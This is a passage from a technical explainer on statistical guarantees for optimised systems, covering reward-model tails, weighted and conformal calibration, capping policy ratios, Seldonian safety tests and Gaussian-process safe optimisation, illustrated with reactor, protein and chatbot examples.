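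Their tests found little sign of heavy tails in existing reward models. They scored 16,000 answers from a 7-billion-parameter chatbot with the Starling reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best one in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by only about 0.026 at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for that much divergence. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. The blog post says heavy tails are more likely when rewards come from open-ended environments, such as financial returns or a physics simulator that agents exploit to produce values thousands of times larger than normal.

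The positive result requires errors that are independent of the true value as well as light-tailed, so light tails alone don't make optimisation safe. Kwa and colleagues note that other researchers have seen true performance fall under heavy optimisation, and they suspect the errors depend on the true value. They describe a case where light-tailed errors occur only in answers of middling value. Nearly all the highest scores then go to middling answers, so a harder search stops finding better ones.

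The blog post suggests two remedies: capping the ratio, as a quantilizer does, or bounding the reward. A ratio cap of β works even with heavy tails, because it limits average harm to β times its reference level. Bounded rewards also cap the ratio. With a KL penalty of weight τ, the ideal model's probabilities are proportional to P(x)·exp(reward/τ), so if rewards lie between −1 and 1, no answer becomes more than exp(2/τ) times as probable as it was under P. This cap is about 55 at τ = 0.5, but almost 500 million at τ = 0.1. Bounding the reward can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, which gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

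## Can calibration correct for the shift the optimiser causes?

Calibration can correct for the shift if the optimiser draws its output at random from a known distribution that overlaps well with the calibration data, but not if the optimiser is an exact solver that returns a point on the boundary of the learned constraint. The corrections all use the likelihood ratio w(x) from the previous section to weight individual calibration points, whereas the ratio bound uses only the largest value of w(x).

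### Weighting the calibration data

Split conformal prediction assumes that the new residual is equally likely to take any position in the ranking. This fails when the new input comes from a different distribution P*, because the inputs that P* favours are more likely to be the new one. Suppose somebody knows all m + 1 inputs but not which of them came from P*. The chance that it was xᵢ is

w(xᵢ) / ( w(x₁) + … + w(xₘ₊₁) ).

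Weighted conformal prediction uses these chances as weights instead of weighting every point equally. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) credits the method to Tibshirani and colleagues (2019). The margin is the smallest residual for which the calibration points with residuals no larger than it carry at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the new point's weight, but that point's residual is unknown, so the method treats the residual as infinite. With equal weights, this is ordinary conformal prediction. The method also requires covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for each input stays the same.

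Suppose a tenth of random reactor designs run hot, and every hot design has a larger residual than any cool one. An optimiser picks a hot design half the time and chooses at random within each group. Hot designs then have a weight of 5 and cool ones 5/9. Suppose also that ten of 99 calibration designs are hot. The ordinary 90% margin is the 90th smallest residual, which is the smallest of the ten hot ones. It covers a new hot design only one time in eleven, so coverage under the optimiser falls to about 55%. The weighted margin is the second-largest hot residual. It covers a new hot design nine times in eleven, so overall coverage is about 91%.

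If the new point carries more than α of the total weight, no finite margin is large enough. With a 90% target (α = 0.1) and 99 calibration points whose weights average 1, this happens when the new point's weight exceeds 11.

### When the data also choose the inputs

Weighted conformal prediction takes P* as fixed in advance. In design problems, the data used to fit the model also determine which inputs people try next, so P* depends on those data. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift. Their motivating example is a protein engineer who measures some sequences, fits a model to the results, and uses the model to propose a sequence that should be better than any of those measured.

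The method weights each training point by swapping it with the new point. For training point i, it refits the model with the new point in place of point i, then calculates how likely the design procedure would have been to propose xᵢ. Dividing this by the probability of xᵢ under the original distribution gives the weight. Because the new point's outcome is unknown, the method repeats the calculation for each possible outcome and keeps those whose residuals are not unusually large compared with the weighted training residuals.

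Fannjiang and colleagues prove that the resulting interval covers the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α, for any model and any number of data points. The design procedure can depend on the data in any way that ignores their order. The main condition is that, for every dataset, the procedure gives zero probability to any set of inputs that had zero probability in the original distribution.

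In general, the method has to refit the model for every training point and every possible outcome. For ridge regression and Gaussian processes, n + 1 fits are enough because the predictions are linear in the unknown outcome. With plenty of data, an engineer can avoid the refitting by holding out a calibration set that influences neither the model nor the designs, which makes the ordinary weights valid again. In constraint learning, however, a margin computed from the calibration set changes which designs the optimiser can choose, so the designs depend on the calibration data again.

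The first experiment used fluorescent proteins that combine two parent proteins differing at 13 positions. Earlier researchers had measured the brightness of all 8,192 combinations, so Fannjiang and colleagues knew the true outcome for any design. They fitted a ridge regression to 96, 192 or 384 random sequences, then drew a design with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). A larger λ favours designs with high predicted brightness more strongly. Over 2,000 trials per setting, coverage for blue fluorescence stayed near the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%.

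The intervals grew wider as λ increased. With 96 training sequences and λ = 4, many of them contained the whole range of brightness in the dataset, so they were valid but useless. For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but beyond λ = 2 the bottom of the interval became less likely to exceed the brightness of one of the parents. The predictions alone gave no reason to stop at λ = 2.

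Ordinary weights, which ignore the feedback, often gave intervals wider than necessary. This error was on the safe side here, but no theorem guarantees that it always will be.

In the second experiment, the researchers designed shell proteins for a virus used in gene therapy, using more than 8.5 million labelled sequences. They fitted a neural network to most of the data and calibrated on 10,000 held-out sequences. Coverage was again very close to 90%. More than 17% of designs received an infinite interval at the highest setting, λ = 7, but almost none did at λ = 4 and below.

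Real projects often run several rounds, and the design procedure in each depends on all the earlier results. Prinster, Stanton, Liu and Saria extended the weighting to this case in 2024. In their method, a point's weight is the total probability of all the orders in which the data could have arrived with that point last. Ten points have 3,628,800 possible orders, so exact weights soon become impossible to compute as points are added.

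### Choosing a policy with the same data

A policy assigns a probability to each possible output in a given context, such as a prompt. Each λ in the protein experiments defines a different policy. Fannjiang and colleagues recommend comparing interval widths across values of λ and choosing a value that acceptably balances predicted fitness and certainty. But Prinster and colleagues, who include Fannjiang, point out that the coverage guarantee no longer holds once someone uses the intervals to choose the policy.

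This happens because the optimiser's curse also applies to choosing among policies. Suppose the limit on violations is 10%, and ten candidate policies all have a true rate of 12%. Each estimated rate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two percentage points, so each policy has a 16% chance of an estimate below the limit. If the errors were independent, at least one policy would appear safe 82% of the time, and the developer would deploy it. Estimates from the same data are correlated, which lowers this figure but doesn't remove the bias.

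In principle, the weights could account for the choice, because they allow any design procedure. But the choice depends on the intervals, the intervals depend on the weights, and the weights depend on how the choice is made. According to Prinster and colleagues, a 2023 method by Stanton, Maddox and Wilson had a similar circularity.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a setting from calibration data and still have a guarantee for the setting chosen. Prinster and colleagues attribute it to Angelopoulos, Bates, Fisch, Lei and Schuster (2024). Let Lᵢ(θ) be the loss on calibration point i at setting θ, where a higher θ is more cautious and no loss exceeds B. The method picks the lowest θ for which

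( L₁(θ) + … + Lₙ(θ) + B ) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B stands for the unknown loss on the next point. The expected loss on that point is then at most α. If the loss is 1 when the residual exceeds the margin θ and 0 otherwise, this gives the split conformal margin.

The proof compares the chosen setting with the one the method would pick if the next loss were also available. That ideal setting keeps the expected loss at or below α. The chosen setting is at least as cautious, so its expected loss is also at most α if the losses are monotone, meaning that more caution never increases the loss. This condition can fail, for example, when a chatbot removes low-confidence claims and the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. If an answer has two true claims and one false one, removing a true claim raises the loss from a third to a half.

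Prinster and colleagues extend the method to such losses by starting at the most cautious θ, lowering it step by step, and stopping before the first failure, so that every more cautious setting has also passed. The expected loss can still exceed α. In their example with two calibration points and one test point, the test point's loss is 1.5α whichever of the three points it is. They therefore also require that a small change in θ changes each loss by at most K times as much, and that replacing one calibration point moves the chosen θ by at most ε on average. The expected loss is then at most α + Kε.

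They tested the extension on medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which another model had split into individual claims. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the share of false claims among those kept was at or below the target at every level. The extension kept at least as many true claims as the two comparison methods, and often many more. However, the experiment filters the content of the answers and doesn't change how likely the chatbot is to give each one, so it doesn't test a correction for an optimiser's shift.

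### Conformal Policy Control

Many constraints have no setting that changes the loss. A protein either can or can't be made, whatever threshold the engineer chooses. Conformal Policy Control puts the setting on the policy instead. It starts with a reference policy π₀ that is already safe enough and an optimised policy πₜ of unknown safety, and mixes them by capping the ratio between them:

π_β(a | x) = min( πₜ(a | x), β · π₀(a | x) ) / ψ,

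where ψ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A very small β gives back the reference policy, and a very large β gives the optimised one.

In this example, a prompt has four possible answers, A to D, and only D is harmful. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 50%, 30%, 19% and 1%. Optimisation changes these to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The table shows the effect of capping.

| β | A | B | C | D (harmful) |
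|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (reference policy) | 50% | 30% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 38% | 2% |
| 5 | 15.4% | 30.8% | 46.2% | 7.7% |
| 40 (optimised policy) | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

At β = 5, the capped policy keeps much of the change from optimisation and makes C even more likely than the optimised policy does. Capping doesn't require knowing which answers are harmful. It limits D only because D has become 40 times as likely, and it would limit an excellent new answer in the same way. Dividing by ψ also raises the actual cap from β to β/ψ, so at β = 5, D is 7.7 times as likely as under the reference policy.

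To choose β, the method collects outputs from the reference policy and records the loss ℓᵢ of each. It then goes through a grid of values in increasing order. At each β it weights the calibration outputs by how much more likely they are under the capped policy, and checks whether

w̃₁ℓ₁ + … + w̃ₙℓₙ + w̃_max · B ≤ α.

The weights w̃ add up to 1, and w̃_max is the largest weight the next output could have. The search stops at the first β that fails and returns the one before it, so every more cautious value has also passed, as in the extension above.

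Suppose the limit is 5% and the developer has 999 calibration answers: 500 As, 300 Bs, 189 Cs and 10 Ds. On a fine grid, the search stops at about β = 2.86, where the true rate of harm is 4.6%. A developer who knew the true rates could raise β to 3.16. The difference comes from the w̃_max term, which acts like an eleventh harmful answer.

The developer can sample from the capped policy without computing ψ, which matters when there are too many possible outputs to sum over. Rejection sampling draws an answer from the optimised policy, accepts it with probability min(1, βπ₀/πₜ), and draws again if it is rejected. At β = 5 it always accepts A, B and C, accepts D one time in eight, and accepts 65% of draws overall. For β below 1, it is more efficient to draw from the reference policy and accept with probability min(1, πₜ/(βπ₀)).

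### The theorem and its stability term

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the deployed policy satisfies

E[Lₜ] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen β when one data point replaces another. With losses of 0 or 1, a 10% limit and an ε of 2%, the bound is 11.8%.

The theorem has no counterpart to the constant K, because the loss of an output doesn't depend on β. The policy's probabilities do depend on β, but doubling β can at most double or halve any of them. The developer therefore doesn't have to assume anything about how smoothly harm varies in the real world.

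The size of ε still matters, and it can be large when violations are rare. With only 99 calibration answers (50 As, 30 Bs, 18 Cs and one D), the search in the example would stop at β = 1.5. If one A were replaced with a second D, it would stop at 0.76. Prinster and colleagues describe a stricter target that compensates for the extra term for losses that vary with the setting, and say that a similar adjustment would work for policies.

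The theorem also assumes that the weights are exact. In the first round they are proportional to the capped ratios, so they are easy to calculate, provided the developer trained the optimised policy on separate data. In later rounds they involve every possible order of the data. The implementation instead treats all past policies as a single mixture and estimates w̃_max from the largest weight in a sample. The theorem doesn't cover these approximations, so the evidence for them is experimental.

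### Tests of capping

One set of tests used active learning, in which a model selects the data points to be labelled next. On three datasets (robot-arm movement, aerofoil noise and healthcare use), a Gaussian process favoured the points where its predictions were most uncertain. The researchers added an artificial constraint that made many of those points infeasible. Capping kept violations at the 20% limit while the model's test error fell, and in some cases the final error was lower than without the cap.

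The hardest test was to design sequences of 32 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of 32, that scored well on a function imitating protein design. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed the sequences, and the researchers retrained it on the results after each round. Without capping, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. With capping, the share stayed close to the chosen limit, and the scores still improved.

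Failure-rate limits above 60% gave slightly better final scores than no control, probably because the model used fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences. This is encouraging for laboratory budgets, but a policy that may fail more than 60% of the time isn't safe in the ordinary sense, and the result doesn't show that a strict limit would leave final scores intact.

A supplementary test compared capping with a standard constrained optimiser on a two-variable problem with a 40% limit on violations. The standard method exceeded the limit at all three randomness settings tested. Capping kept violations well below the limit and achieved similar or better rewards.

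### What the guarantee requires

The reference policy must already be within the risk limit, and the method can't establish this by itself. For a chatbot, the starting model might qualify. A uniform distribution over reactor designs would not meet a 10% limit, because about four fifths of random designs yield too little. An engineer would first need a way to generate designs of which at least 90% yield enough.

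The losses must also come from the true constraint. If a developer scored the calibration answers with a learned cost model, the guarantee would cover that model's scores rather than actual harm.

The developer must know the probability that each policy assigns to every output. Language models provide these probabilities, but many design procedures don't. If the developer has to estimate the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, the estimation error undermines the guarantee. The contexts must also keep coming from the same distribution as during calibration. A chatbot calibrated on ordinary users' questions may need recalibration when people start trying to make it misbehave.

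Even when all of this holds, the guarantee limits risk only on average over contexts and calibration sets. Like marginal coverage, it doesn't limit the risk for any particular prompt.

### Exact solvers

Thind and colleagues prove that weighting is impossible when the learned constraint is active at the returned decision. As the previous section explained, the returned decisions then all lie on a boundary M that has probability zero under P. If a likelihood ratio w existed, the probability of M under P* would be the integral of w over M with respect to P, which is zero for any w. But that probability is one, because the optimiser always returns a point in M, so no likelihood ratio exists. In practice, every calibration design would get a weight of zero and the margin would be infinite.

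The result assumes that any correction added to the conformal margin doesn't depend on the calibration data. It rules out weighting for the usual constraint-learning solvers, including mixed-integer solvers and gradient-based methods, when the inputs are continuous and the constraint is active for some share of the objectives. If the objective is linear, weighting usually fails even when the constraint is inactive, because the solution then usually lies at a corner of the input ranges, which also has probability zero under a continuous P.

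Capping doesn't solve the problem either. If the optimised policy always returns one point that the reference policy has no chance of producing, the capped probabilities are zero everywhere. Prinster and colleagues suggest mixing a little of the reference policy into the optimised one when the two don't overlap properly. With an exact solver, capping that mixture gives back the reference policy, which is safe but has none of the benefit of the optimisation.

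Calibration data can still be weighted when the optimiser samples its outputs. Best-of-n selection, quantilizers, language models and the protein designers' exponential rule all have finite ratios if the reference distribution covers their outputs. For best-of-16 sampling, the ratio is at most 16, so a finite 90% margin needs about 144 calibration points, compared with nine for a random input. The scores and any filter must not use the calibration data, because that would reintroduce the feedback.

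An engineer could also randomise an exact solver's output by choosing a design at random from a small box around it. If the box covers 5% of the range of each of the reactor's five inputs, a design inside it is 3.2 million times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling. A finite 90% margin would then take about 29 million uniformly sampled calibration designs, of which about nine would fall in the box. Drawing nine designs directly from the box and testing those would take far less work.

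## Can the optimiser's output be tested after the search?

The optimiser's output can be tested after the search, as long as the tests are new. A search favours outputs on which the learned constraint is wrong, but it can't favour outputs that do well on test cases nobody has drawn yet. Once an engineer has fixed the model, the margin and the solver, each new test is an independent trial with the same chance of failure. Estimating that chance from the tests requires no likelihood ratio, so the method works for exact solvers too. In the earlier example with five bad reactor designs, running the simulator once on a bad design that the search returned would have exposed the failure.

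If the optimiser returns a single design and a simulator can check it, the check shows whether the design meets the true constraint. Statistics are needed when the same system will solve many problems and nobody can check every answer. Thind and colleagues consider this second case, in which prices and demands keep changing and simulating each new decision is often too slow or too costly, so the engineer checks a sample before deployment. In each trial, the engineer draws an objective (or, for a chatbot, a prompt), runs the whole system and compares the output with the true constraint. The share of trials that fail directly estimates the selected risk.

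### How many trials are enough?

Suppose n trials produce no violations. A system with risk r would do this with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. To claim a risk below γ with confidence 1 − δ, the engineer needs enough trials that a system with a risk of exactly γ would pass with probability at most δ:

(1 − γ)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − γ).

For a risk below 1% with 95% confidence, this gives 298.1, so the engineer needs 299 trials without a violation. Lowering the risk target to 0.1% raises the number to 2,995. Keeping the 1% target but raising the confidence to 99% increases it much less, to 459.

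This zero-failure rule rejects many good systems. A system with a risk of 0.5%, half the limit, gets through 299 trials without a violation only 22% of the time. A longer test can tolerate a few violations, and the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934, gives the number. After v violations in n trials, the bound U is the risk at which v or fewer violations would occur with probability exactly δ:

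Pr( Bin(n, U) ≤ v ) = δ,

where Bin(n, U) is the number of violations in n independent trials that each fail with probability U. The system passes if U is at most γ. With v = 0, this is the zero-failure rule again. The table shows tests for a 1% target at 95% confidence.

| Violations allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a system with a 0.5% risk passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
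| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |

The engineer has to choose a row before testing. If an engineer plans 299 trials, sees one violation and then extends the test to 473 trials, the probability that a system with a 1% risk will pass rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

### Seldonian algorithms

A learning algorithm can include such a test as its last step. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

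Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a(D) is the solution the algorithm returns, and g is a measure of undesirable behaviour that the user chooses. Only the data are random. The user doesn't have to know the value of g for any solution, but must provide a way to estimate it, for example by labelling harmful outcomes.

UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the same research group, gives a basic version:

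1. Split the data into candidate data and safety data.
2. Using only the candidate data, find the solution with the best objective value among those predicted to pass the safety test.
3. Estimate g for this one solution at each of the m safety points, and compute an upper bound on its true average: the sample mean plus t · (standard deviation)/√m, where t comes from Student's distribution.
4. Return the solution if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

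The algorithm predicts the test result in step 2 with the same formula, using the mean and standard deviation from the candidate data and doubling the second term. The tutorial calls this doubling a hack. Without it, too many candidates fail the test, probably because the search overfits the candidate data and finds solutions that look safer on that data than they are.

Suppose 1,000 data points are split as in UMass Amherst's *Safety Test*, with 40% used to choose a candidate and 60% for the safety test. If g has a standard deviation of 0.2, a solution passes the safety test at 95% confidence when its average g on the 600 safety points is −0.013 or lower. The search accepts only solutions whose average g on the candidate data is −0.027 or lower. A solution can therefore look about 0.013 safer on the candidate data than it is and still pass.

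The inflated bound affects only how often the algorithm finds a solution. The guarantee comes entirely from the safety test, so it holds even if step 2 is crude, provided that step never uses the safety data. Nobody knows the best way to split the data into candidate and safety sets, and the tutorial describes its own split as arbitrary. More candidate data tend to give a better candidate but leave fewer points for the safety test, which widens the test's bound.

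The bound in step 3 assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on this assumption quasi-Seldonian. The assumption is dangerous when violations are rare, because the test may contain none. The standard deviation is then zero, so the upper bound on the violation rate is also zero, however small the sample. A system that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of showing no violations in 20 trials, and would then pass the test for any target. Hoeffding's inequality, which Thomas and colleagues also use, avoids the assumption, but it would require 14,979 trials without a violation to establish a risk below 1%. For outcomes that are simply safe or unsafe, the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid at any sample size and needs only 299 such trials.

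Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm adjusted the rule that sets the insulin dose before each meal, under the constraint that low blood sugar must not become more common. A standard algorithm often returned rules that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the original rule with one to five months of data. Trying each new rule on the patient would expose them to the risk the constraint is meant to limit. UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics* explains that algorithms of this kind instead estimate a new rule's effects from data collected under the old one. This again requires overlap between the old and new rules.

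They also predicted the university grades of 43,303 students in Brazil from entrance exams. Standard methods overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's, a difference of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale according to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*. The Seldonian versions limited the difference to 0.05 with about 95% probability. Chittepu and colleagues use the same split and safety test for chatbots.

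The optimiser's output still needs to be tested even when the objective includes a heavy penalty. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) show in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* that, with little data, a search can find a solution that has no measured discrimination in the sample but discriminates substantially when applied to new people, however large the penalty.

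### When nothing passes

An algorithm may return no solution because there is too little data to reach the requested confidence, or because the user's requirements conflict. Returning no solution counts as safe, so an algorithm that never returns one satisfies the Seldonian condition for any δ. The guarantee is therefore useful only with evidence of how often the algorithm finds a solution.

Abstaining is harmless if there is something safe to fall back on. The diabetes patient can keep the old dosing rule, and a chatbot's developer can keep the previous model, but a new reactor may have no earlier design to return to.

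The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe solution, not what fraction of the returned solutions are unsafe. Suppose a company puts 100 systems through the 299-trial test. Ten have a risk of 0.5% and the other 90 are just over the 1% limit. About two of the ten will pass, along with four or five of the 90, so about two thirds of the approved systems exceed the limit. This happens even though each test works as promised, because most of the systems submitted were over the limit.

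### Certifying an optimiser's decisions

Thind and colleagues apply the same idea to exact solvers in a procedure called selected-risk calibration. The version with the simplest margins adds

η · ( (1 − θ) + θ · û(x)/ū )

to the learned constraint, where û(x) is the predicted size of the model's error at x and ū is its median over the calibration inputs. The number θ sets the shape, from constant (θ = 0) to fully proportional to û (θ = 1), and η sets the size. For a given target cost, the procedure is:

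1. For each of five shapes, solve 100 objectives repeatedly and adjust η until the average cost is within 1% of the target. Costs are known, so this needs no simulator.
2. Solve 300 new objectives with each of the five margins, check the returned decisions in the simulator, and keep the margin with the fewest violations.
3. Lock that margin.
4. Solve another 300 objectives with it and count the violations. If the solver finds no feasible solution, this also counts as a violation.
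5. Certify the margin if the Clopper–Pearson bound is no higher than the risk target.

Step 2 tends to underestimate the winning margin's violation rate because of the optimiser's curse. Step 4 removes this bias by using objectives that did not influence the choice. The engineer repeats the procedure at several target costs and deploys the lowest-cost certified margin, or none if every margin fails.

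The researchers ran this eight times on the methane reactor and eight times on the Williams–Otto plant, which gave 40 margins. The target was a selected risk of at most 0.12. They wanted at most a 5% chance of certifying any unsafe margin among the 40, so they allowed each margin an error probability of 0.05/40, or 0.125%. A margin therefore passed if it had at most 19 violations in 300.

A limit of 19 in 300 is strict, since that is only 6.3%. A test of a single margin at 95% confidence would allow 26. A margin with a true risk of 8%, well within the target, would pass about 71% of the time with a limit of 26 but only about 17% of the time with a limit of 19.

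Of the 40 margins, 28 passed. The researchers rechecked 30 of the 40 on 200 fresh objectives each. None of the 22 that had passed had a violation rate above the target, and the highest rate was 0.050. All eight that had failed were above the target, with rates between 0.13 and 0.20. The test separated safe margins from unsafe ones impressively well, although this was easier because few margins had risks close to the target.

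Certifying all 40 again on new objectives changed one decision. A reactor margin that had passed with 18 violations in 300 objectives failed with 28 in another 300. It had 10 in 200 in its recheck, so its violation rate over all 800 objectives was 7%. The margin was probably safe all along and failed the second time because the test is strict.

In two of the 16 runs, no margin passed. In one of these, on the reactor, raising the target cost to allow more caution reduced the violations only from 59 to 49 and then 48 in 300. An engineer in that position would need a better model or a different kind of margin.

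Each target cost took 1,800 simulator calls: 1,500 to choose among the five shapes and 300 for the certificate. Thind and colleagues acknowledge that these calls could have been used to improve the model. An engineer could avoid most of them by choosing a shape in advance. Choosing the constant margin in advance would have lost little for the reactor, where the procedure selected it 22 times out of 24, but the procedure never selected it for the Williams–Otto plant.

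### Repeated tests

Reusing a test can make it worthless. Suppose a chatbot answers 3% of prompts harmfully, so it gives about nine harmful answers on a test of 299 prompts. The developer trains it to refuse those prompts and repeats the test. The chatbot now passes without a violation, but its risk on new prompts is still nearly 3%. The developer has optimised against the test set, just as the original search optimised against the learned constraint.

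UMass Amherst therefore warns that after "No Solution Found", the next run must use entirely new safety data. This limits the chance of error in each run, but the total chance still grows if a developer keeps going until something passes. If each attempt produces a system just over the limit, each has nearly a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 20 passes is about 64%. To keep the total error below 5%, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first attempt and halve it for each later one. The zero-failure rule then requires 368 new trials for the first attempt, 437 for the second and 505 for the third.

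If the developer lists all K candidates before the test, the candidates can share one set of trials. Testing each at an error level of δ/K keeps the chance of approving any unsafe candidate at or below δ. This follows from the union bound, which adds up the error chances and also gave the margin for N candidates. Thind and colleagues used it for their 40 margins. The bound holds even though the results on shared trials are correlated. The required number of trials grows slowly with K. For a 1% target with no violations, 40 candidates need 666 trials and a million need 1,673.

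When test results influence later candidates, K has to include every candidate the developer might have tried. If the developer learns only "fail" each time and stops at the first pass, each attempt has one possible candidate, so K is the maximum number of attempts. If the developer continues after both passes and failures, every result doubles the number of possible next candidates. Forty attempts could then involve about a trillion candidates and would need 3,057 trials. If the developer sees which of the n prompts failed, there are up to 2ⁿ possible next candidates, and no number of trials is enough.

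Learn then Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates, Candès, Jordan and Lei introduced in 2021, chooses settings by testing many hypotheses. Each hypothesis is that a particular setting's risk exceeds the target, and the engineer may use any setting whose hypothesis is rejected. The union bound is one way to control the total error. Another is to order the settings before seeing the test data, usually from most to least cautious, test each in turn at the full 5% level, and stop at the first failure. To approve any unsafe setting, the procedure would first have to approve the earliest unsafe one in the list, which happens at most 5% of the time. For one run of selected-risk calibration, this would allow 26 violations per margin instead of 19. However, an unlucky failure early in the list ends the procedure even if later settings are safe.

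Dwork and colleagues' 2015 reusable holdout is for analysts who don't know in advance what they will want to test. An algorithm answers the analyst's questions, so the analyst never sees the held-out data. For each question, the algorithm compares the result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out result with some noise added, and it can do this only a fixed number of times. Many questions can therefore share the same data, provided few of them reveal overfitting. The noise is a problem for strict safety targets, because telling a risk of 0.5% from one of 1% requires noise well below half a percentage point. Keeping the noise that low takes a large held-out set.

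*SNPL* (2025) uses the whole dataset for both learning and evaluation while keeping a high-confidence guarantee. It does this by making the choice of policy stable, so that no single data point affects it much. The paper argues that data splitting and multiple testing often leave too little statistical power.

### After a system passes

A certificate covers only the exact system the engineer tested. Thind and colleagues point out that a different solver, or the same solver with a different number of starting points, can return different decisions. A better solver could be less safe, because it might find lenient errors that the old one missed. A retrained chatbot also needs its own test, even if the retraining was meant to make it safer.

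Labelling errors make the certificate less reliable. If annotators miss 30% of harmful answers at random, a test showing that the labelled risk is below 1% shows only that the true risk is below about 1.4%. If optimisation has produced harmful answers that look harmless to annotators, the test may miss nearly all of them, and more trials won't help. Annotators can also make a safe chatbot fail. If they wrongly flag 1% of safe answers, a chatbot that is always safe has only a 5% chance of completing 299 trials with no recorded violation.

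The result also depends on where the test objectives came from. Thind and colleagues drew theirs equally from five families, so a total risk of 12% could mean a 60% failure rate in one family and none in the others. Thind and colleagues also prove that if future objectives come from a different distribution, the risk rises by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. A distance of 0.1 could raise a certified 12% to 22%. When someone deliberately chooses the objective, such as a user searching for prompts that make a chatbot misbehave, the distance can be as large as 1, and the certificate then gives no protection.

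## Can a bound hold at every input at once?

A bound can hold at every input at once, but only if somebody supplies a fact about the true constraint that the data can't provide. The promise is

Pr( h(x) ≤ ĥ(x) + q(x) for every x ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the margin q(x) can vary between inputs. Ordinary coverage lets the padded model be too lenient at some inputs, and an optimiser can find them. Under this stronger promise no such inputs exist unless the whole bound fails, which happens with probability at most δ however hard the search is. The margin for N candidates in an earlier section was a bound of this kind for a finite list. A continuous range has infinitely many inputs, and the true constraint could rise sharply between any two data points unless something rules that out.

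For the motor in the section on cautious models, the extra fact could be a bound on how quickly heating rises with speed. The engineer has measured a heating of 16 at speed 4, and the limit is 25. Suppose they also know that heating rises by at most 10 per unit of speed, which is true up to speed 5. At any higher speed x, the heating is then at most 16 + 10(x − 4), which reaches 25 at a speed of 4.9. The true heating there is 24.0, so the motor is safe. A new measurement at 4.9 allows a speed of 4.999, and repeating this step brings the speed closer to the true optimum of 5 without ever passing it.

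The 10 in this example is a Lipschitz constant, the most a function can change per unit of distance. An engineer can't work it out from the five measurements. The steepest rise between any two of them is 7, and an engineer who used 7 would choose a speed of 5.29, where the heating is 27.9.

### Gaussian-process bounds

The Gaussian-process chance constraint described earlier adds a fixed multiple of the standard deviation σ(x) to the prediction μ(x), and treats the true function as random. A uniform bound treats the function as fixed and only the measurement noise as random. With probability at least 1 − δ,

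h(x) ≤ μₜ(x) + βₜ · σₜ(x) for every input x and every number of measurements t.

(This β is a multiplier and has nothing to do with the cap on the likelihood ratio.) Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a version that a computer can evaluate, based on a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori:

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) · √( ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

Kₜ is the matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs. The kernel describes how closely the outcomes at two inputs are related. R limits the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance assumed in the fit, and I is the identity matrix. The extra fact is B, which must be at least as large as the norm of the true function in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the family of functions the kernel can build.

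The norm measures both the size of a function and how abruptly it changes. If the kernel equals 1 for identical inputs, one kernel-shaped bump of height 5 has a norm of 5, and two such bumps far apart have a norm of about 7.1. A bump of height 0.5 has a norm of 0.5, but a function that swings from 0.5 to −0.5 between two inputs with a kernel value of 0.9 has a norm of at least 2.2.

Valid multipliers are large compared with 1.645, the usual multiplier for a 95% chance constraint. With B = 10, δ = 1%, and both R² and λ set to a noise variance of 0.01, β is 13.7 after one measurement. After a hundred measurements, β ranges from 14.3 if they were all at the same input to 31.7 if they were at unrelated inputs.

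### SafeOpt

In some problems the search itself can do damage. Each new setting of a robot's controller is a physical experiment, so the settings tried along the way have to be safe as well as the final one. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from at least one design known to be safe and repeats four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to all measurements so far and compute the upper bound u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x).
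2. For each design x already in the safe set, add every design x′ for which u(x) + L · d(x, x′) ≤ 0, where L is a Lipschitz constant and d is distance.
3. Within the safe set, find the designs that might be the best and those whose measurement might enlarge the set.
4. Measure whichever of these has the most uncertain value.

As long as the bounds hold, every experiment is safe. With suitable settings, the search also converges to the best design that it can reach safely. It cannot reach a better design that lies beyond an unsafe region. The original algorithm applied its limit to the objective, such as a minimum level of performance. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extended it to several separate constraints in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*.

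### The constants used in practice

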